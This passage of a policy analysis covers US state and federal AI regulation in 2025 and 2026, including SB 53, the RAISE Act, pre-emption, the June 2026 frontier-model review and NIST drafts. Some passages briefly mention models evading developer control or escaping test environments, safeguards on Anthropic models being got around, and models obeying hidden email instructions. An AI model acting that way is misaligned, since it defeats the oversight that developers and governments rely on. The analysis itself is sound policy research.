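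The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and education. Companies must tell people about the tools, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review on request. They no longer need a risk management programme or annual impact assessments. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a side-by-side comparison of the two laws, lists no governance duties under the new one, though it suggests companies keep an inventory of their AI tools.

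The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). SIIA had warned that laws like Colorado's could make voluntary guidance compulsory, but no company ever had to meet the requirement. A company that prepared for it may still benefit in Texas, where the AI RMF would very probably count as a recognised framework.

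### California and New York: standards in general

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they approach ten subjects, the first of which is incorporating national and international standards and best practices.

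The law does not define "national standards". The Generative AI Profile is final guidance from a national standards agency, so a developer could reasonably cite it as one. The misuse-risk draft would be harder to justify citing because NIST never finished it, though a developer might present some of its recommendations as best practice. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer could therefore comply without using any NIST document, as long as it described its approach.

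SB 53 can nevertheless make NIST's advice binding, which NIST itself cannot do. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to follow Practice 4.2 of the misuse-risk draft and compare its red team's skill, time and money with those of a likely attacker. The developer must then keep that promise, even though the recommendation is voluntary and the draft is unfinished. It can amend the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

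This gives developers a reason to be vague. A company that promises to "consider relevant national standards" takes on much less risk than one that commits to a numbered practice, and the law does not reward the more specific promise. Developers may therefore write frameworks that mention NIST but commit them to little.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same wording on standards, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois legislators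 had also passed a frontier safety bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published that month.

Both states also reused parts of the 2023 order unrelated to NIST's publications. The 10²⁶ threshold is the one President Biden set for the federal reporting duty. Both laws count later training together with the original run, a point BIS had left unclear in its proposed rule. Their definitions of catastrophic risk also include a model that evades its developer's control, a danger that the order named but NIST's guidance left out.

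Large developers must normally send California and New York a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it and to New York within 72 hours. Neither law requires them to report planned training runs or large computing clusters, which the federal rule would have required.

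### When federal guidance can replace a state report

California and New York each allow a state office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on reporting incidents. The document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses this alternative must declare it. After that, the developer breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standards, even if the federal document is voluntary. New York also requires the developer to provide a copy of each report it sends to federal authorities.

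NIST could therefore write guidance that binds any developer that chooses to follow it. None of the documents written under the 2023 order would qualify. The Generative AI Profile and the misuse-risk draft give advice on incident reports, but neither sets a deadline. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are closer because they cover notifying the government. They would still need to match the states' reporting deadlines and cover the same kinds of incident, including harm from deliberate misuse, which they exclude.

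California may also adjust its thresholds to federal ones. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider thresholds in federal guidance and, where this fits the law's purposes, align with definitions in federal law or regulation. A new NIST definition of a frontier model could influence the recommendation, but the department would not have to follow it.

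### Federal pre-emption

All these uses of NIST's work depend on states keeping their power to regulate AI. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and the Trump administration wants a single national standard. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed one, so the state laws remain enforceable.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. According to The Next Web (2026), the order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and required the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws by 11 March 2026. It also required the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws, and made some broadband funding depend on states' AI policies. By June, only the Justice Department had met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation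 (2026).

The law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War* that an executive order cannot pre-empt state law by itself. The administration must persuade a court that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution, and Manatt considers several of the administration's likely arguments untested. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, advised that state AI laws stay in force unless a court or Congress acts.

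The threat to funding could still influence states before a court rules on it. In a signing message attached to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), the governor told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules. Newsom, by contrast, wrote when he signed SB 53 that California would need to align its law with national standards if they maintained or exceeded the bill's protections (Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025)).

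The administration continued to oppose state AI laws in 2026. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although Colorado had already repealed the law.

Members of Congress have put forward several versions of a national law:

- **Great American AI Act:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
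- **FRONTIER Act:** They introduced this narrower bill on 23 July, after seven weeks of consultation. It would override less state law and require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Commerce official, as Capitol Releases reported. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in a House committee.
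- **Senate draft:** Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The effect of federal pre-emption on the use of NIST's documents depends more on which state laws it covers than on how long it lasts. A law limited to frontier developers could displace the California and New York rules but leave the Texas defence in place, since Texas covers AI systems of every size. A broad ban on state AI laws would remove all three. Congress could also give NIST's work a stronger legal role than any state has, for example by requiring auditors to check companies against it.

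### Federal purchasing

The government can also make voluntary guidance binding by putting it in a contract. OMB, the White House budget office, sets the government's rules for buying and using AI. On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Trump's January order, it replaced its two Biden-era memoranda with new ones.

OMB's M-25-21 requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing a system before use and assessing its effects. An agency could use the Generative AI Profile to plan those tests, but the duty to test comes from OMB. The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and includes rules to protect government data and avoid dependence on one supplier. In December 2025, OMB issued a third, M-26-04, which requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. These terms differ from the profile's advice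 on harmful bias.

The secure development profile, SP 800-218A, has lost some support in federal purchasing. Agencies previously had to get software suppliers to state that they followed practices from the Secure Software Development Framework, on which the profile builds. In January 2026, OMB withdrew this government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what assurance it needs. An agency can still write the profile into a contract for an AI model, which would bind the supplier to whichever of the profile's 48 tasks the contract covered.

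CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, could also give NIST influence over purchasing. If CAISI found that a model often obeyed hidden instructions in emails, GSA could ask the supplier to fix the problem or warn agencies that planned to buy the model. But an agreement between two agencies does not bind suppliers, and the Wilson Center's audit found that the effect of CAISI's evaluations on purchasing is unclear.

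### Companies and ISO/IEC 42001

Developers can adopt NIST's guidance even when no law or contract requires it. NIST has encouraged this through its consortium and CAISI's testing agreements with leading developers. But a company may join the consortium or let CAISI test a model without following the Generative AI Profile. It is unclear how many of the leading developers' safety frameworks cite the profile, SP 800-218A or the misuse-risk draft. California's law should make this easier to check, because it now requires large developers to publish how they incorporate standards.

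Many companies use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Unlike the AI RMF, it allows a company to be certified by an outside auditor. NIST offers a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of one document to similar parts of the other. A certified company can use it to find which of its existing records also support the AI RMF's outcomes, instead of duplicating work.

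A crosswalk shows that two texts overlap, not that a certified company has followed NIST's advice. An auditor might confirm that a company has a process for assessing risk without checking whether it follows the Generative AI Profile's suggestion to test if its chatbot will help with weapons. The crosswalk also uses the current numbering of the AI RMF, so NIST may need to redo it after the revision.

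Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 might be enough for the Texas defence without NIST's documents. The standard is internationally recognised, and Colorado's old law treated it as an alternative to the AI RMF. The Texas attorney general could object that it is a standard for management systems in general and not a "risk management framework", but a court would probably accept it.

There is very little public evidence that any of this has changed what developers do. A company's citation of a NIST document is weak evidence, because the company may already have been running the tests the document describes. Better evidence would be a record of a developer adding a test, delaying a release or restricting access to its weights because of NIST's advice, or a comparison of companies' practices before and after July 2024. No such study appears to be public.

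The October 2024 red-teaming event is still the closest thing to a test of the Generative AI Profile on real products. The state laws could eventually produce better evidence, because a Texas company that relies on the profile will have to show a court what it did to comply, and New York officials will have reason to compare a developer's framework with its conduct.

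## Federal review of frontier models from June 2026

While Congress debated a national AI law, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, setting up a voluntary federal review of the most capable models. Developers can give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA uses a classified test to decide which models qualify, and NIST has only an advisory role. The system has been less voluntary in practice, because ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls to make one developer withdraw two models.

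### What the June order set up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to carry out two tasks.

The departments had to build a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no numerical threshold and does not define the term further. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

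The other task was to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

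The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which can come before its public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, 61 days before the public's. Some summaries instead count the 30 days back from the public release, including *Executive Order on AI and security* (Hirsch and Rockhold, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The order does not explain when the period would fall for a developer that releases a model directly to the public.

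Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore ignore the framework without violating the order.

The three departments must consult NIST's director, acting for the Commerce Secretary, among other officials on both tasks. But the order does not name NIST among those the NSA's director consults on the determination itself. This was a smaller role than NIST had played before. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order does not cancel CAISI's agreements with developers, and Hirsch and Rockhold expected the framework to build on them and replace separately negotiated terms with a standard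 set.

The rest of the order mostly concerns computer defence. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### Why Trump signed it, and what changed after May

The administration had previously favoured regulating AI very lightly. Hirsch and Rockhold linked the change to concern about the newest models, which could reportedly find software flaws with unmatched speed and precision. Because this ability can help both attackers and defenders, the order gives selected defenders a head start. AISI had suggested the same approach in the January 2025 misuse-risk draft.

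According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The main known change is the length of early access, which earlier drafts had set at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

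BGR called the signed order "scaled-back", while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the May draft "nearly identical" to it. Both descriptions could be right if little changed except the access period. The cut from 90 days to 30 is significant because officials could have used the longer period to test a model, wait for the developer to repair its safeguards and test it again. They may now have time only for the first test, especially if the tests involve people as well as software.

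### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

| Point | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Plans or work on a model above 10²⁶ training operations, or ownership of a large computing cluster | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act, which can compel reports | No power to compel developers |
| Information given | Reports on training, weights and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
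| Who tests | The developer | The government |
| Published NIST method | Planned, but NIST never finished it | None, because the benchmarks are classified |

Access to a model gives officials better evidence than a company's report does, because they can choose their own tests and see the model's answers.

The 2026 order covers fewer dangers than the 2023 order's reporting duty, which included biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking. A model that gave serious help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review. This gap may be small for general-purpose models, since the most capable ones tend to be good at both. It is larger for specialised biological models, for which the 2023 order had set a much lower computing threshold.

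The 2026 order also takes effect later in a model's life. Under the 2023 order, a company would have had to report a large training run while it was still being planned. Under the 2026 order, a developer may ask about a model in development, but the access period depends on a planned release. A model kept for internal use may therefore never enter the access period, although it can still escape a test environment or be stolen.

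Hacking ability is a much closer measure than training computation of the danger that officials care about, but developers are not allowed to know the threshold, so they have to ask the government whether a model meets it.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, and a detailed test of hacking could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for mistakes. NIST's draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, recommends that evaluations be transparent and reproducible, but nobody without a security clearance can inspect or reproduce a classified evaluation. The order does allow officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

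The Congressional Research Service identified further weaknesses. The review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the period is too short. Gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for spies. The order provided no new money and left unclear which organisations would build the benchmarks.

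### The export-control action against Anthropic

On 10 June, Hirsch and Rockhold told clients that the framework would give the government no veto over a model's release. Two days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to much the same effect as a veto.

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter after researchers found ways around the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models. The department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item, in this case those models. The legal publication Lawfare reported that the action forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and that they returned on 1 July.

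The letter is the first known case in which export controls on model weights took a model off the market. Mills called it the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, but the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 had also covered the weights of the most advanced models. BIS stopped enforcing that rule before companies had to comply.

Commerce could require an export licence for a model without contradicting the disclaimer in Section 3(c) that the order does not create a licensing system. The disclaimer limits only what Section 3 itself authorises, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers that agencies already have by law.

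### A licensing system in practice?

An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the combination of voluntary review and export controls as licensing in practice. It also cites OpenAI, which initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

The argument is persuasive as a description of the incentives. After June 2026, a developer deciding whether to offer early access knew that Commerce could interrupt its business for weeks at short notice. Few companies with many customers would want to test the government's response to a refusal. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect compliance with the voluntary framework.

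However, two cases are weak evidence of a system. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a cautious release, and Commerce may have acted against Anthropic because of a particular fault in its safeguards rather than because of the framework. A company can still release a model without asking anyone, which it could not do under a licensing law. But the arrangement lacks some protections that usually come with licences, such as public criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

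The question is hard to settle because the framework is secret. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

The 2023 plan also involved some secrecy, since the Defense Production Act protects the confidentiality of companies' answers. But BIS published its proposed rule, so anyone could read and object to the thresholds, the timetable and the subjects of the questions. Under the 2026 framework, the public cannot see the rules either. It is unclear how many developers have taken part, how many models the NSA has designated, or whether officials adopted any of NIST's advice.

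Secrecy also limits how far others can use the framework. Hirsch and Rockhold thought the benchmarks might become purchasing standards, or that NIST might include the order's standards in its Cybersecurity Framework, but NIST could not put classified benchmarks in a public document. California and New York would also struggle to accept an unpublished framework in place of their own incident-reporting rules.

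NIST has continued to announce its own assessments of Chinese models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. The public can therefore learn more from the government about some Chinese models than about American models that go through the classified review.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". It is Executive Order 14434, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). The change applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing laws keep their wording (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*,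 2026).

Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. In federal documents, the term now also covers ordinary AI, so a NIST report on "SI systems" may concern a customer-service chatbot. Giella also found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy".

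A legal definition could have larger effects. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). It is unclear whether the adviser has done so. NIST's duties would stay the same if Congress adopted a definition that matched the current legal meaning of AI, but a definition based on the ordinary meaning of superintelligence would exclude most of the systems that NIST's guidance covers. Until Congress acts, NIST's duties under the National AI Initiative Act still refer to artificial intelligence.

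NIST updated its main AI page the day after the order. The page, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and by 16 October it was using the new name in the voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued for incidents in training and evaluation. The new name does not by itself change the mission that the Commerce Department gave the centre in 2025.

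NIST also began a new series, SP 2400, for its publications on the subject. On 9 November, it released SP 2400-102e2026, a draft update of its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for comment until 18 December. The previous edition, AI 100-2e2025, was in the old "NIST AI" series.

### The draft on evaluating uplift

On 24 November 2026, NIST released SP 2400-801, a draft on evaluating "SI-driven uplift", meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. The comment period ends on 22 February 2027, so NIST cannot finish the document until more than two and a half years after the July 2024 deadline for the red-teaming guidelines.

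AISI had already advised that uplift studies need enough participants. If 20% of people succeed with the model and 10% of a comparison group succeed without it, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-percentage-point uplift at the usual 5% significance level.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If researchers give that group an older model and 16% of its members succeed, the uplift falls to 4 points, and a study would need about 1,450 people per group to have the same chance of detecting it. Studies this large are hardly practical for biological tasks, where participants may need laboratory space and weeks of supervision. Guidance on uplift would be most useful if it helped developers decide how large a study must be for a reassuring result to be meaningful.

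Uplift studies cover only part of what the 2023 order requested. The order's clause on red-teaming called for guidelines on assessing and managing dual-use foundation models. Uplift studies can help assess these models, but they do not establish how a developer should manage the danger. They also differ from red-teaming a model's safeguards, though the two can work together. If researchers give participants a model without safeguards, the study measures what an attacker could gain after defeating those safeguards.

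The draft's subject also overlaps with AI 800-1, the misuse-risk draft, but only in Practice 4.1, on measuring what a model can do, and in the January 2025 appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

SP 2400-801, the uplift draft, seems to expand on one method from AI 800-1 and leave the rest of that document unfinished, rather than replace it. The number fits a replacement, because NIST turned AI 100-2, the catalogue of attacks, into SP 2400-102, and by the same pattern AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. But the catalogue kept its title and subject when its number changed, while the uplift draft has a new title and a much narrower subject. NIST may have begun numbering the centre's documents again from 801. It does not appear to have withdrawn AI 800-1, and the January 2025 draft remains in NIST's list of the centre's news.

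### A proposal for hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a legislative proposal from November, would give NIST a much larger task. It has no named author, and it is unclear who issued it. It is a short policy outline without the sections and definitions of a bill.

Under the proposal, NIST would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies to sort AI into hazard levels and set safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan to implement them.

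The precedents for this are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A laboratory that works with a more dangerous virus needs stricter containment, and its managers do not choose the standard themselves. An AI equivalent might require a company to keep a model's weights on isolated computers once the model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

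The proposal would fill two of the largest gaps in NIST's existing guidance, which leaves such limits to developers and omits loss of control.

Six months would be very little time. NIST has not finished the misuse-risk draft in more than two years, even though that draft avoids the hardest decisions. The comparison with nuclear facilities is also imperfect, because inspectors can weigh radioactive material, while evaluators have no equally reliable way to measure how much a model would help an attacker. It would be more realistic for the agencies to start with a few broad levels and revise them as tests improve than to wait for precise measurements.

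The proposal would place independent federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities and would check whether safeguards matched each model's risk. The proposal limits their work to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions. It does not assign the examiners to NIST, so NIST could remain a standards agency while another body enforced the levels.

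For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the proposal would also require independent testing before use and make contractors disclose known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability and penalties for any resulting harm.
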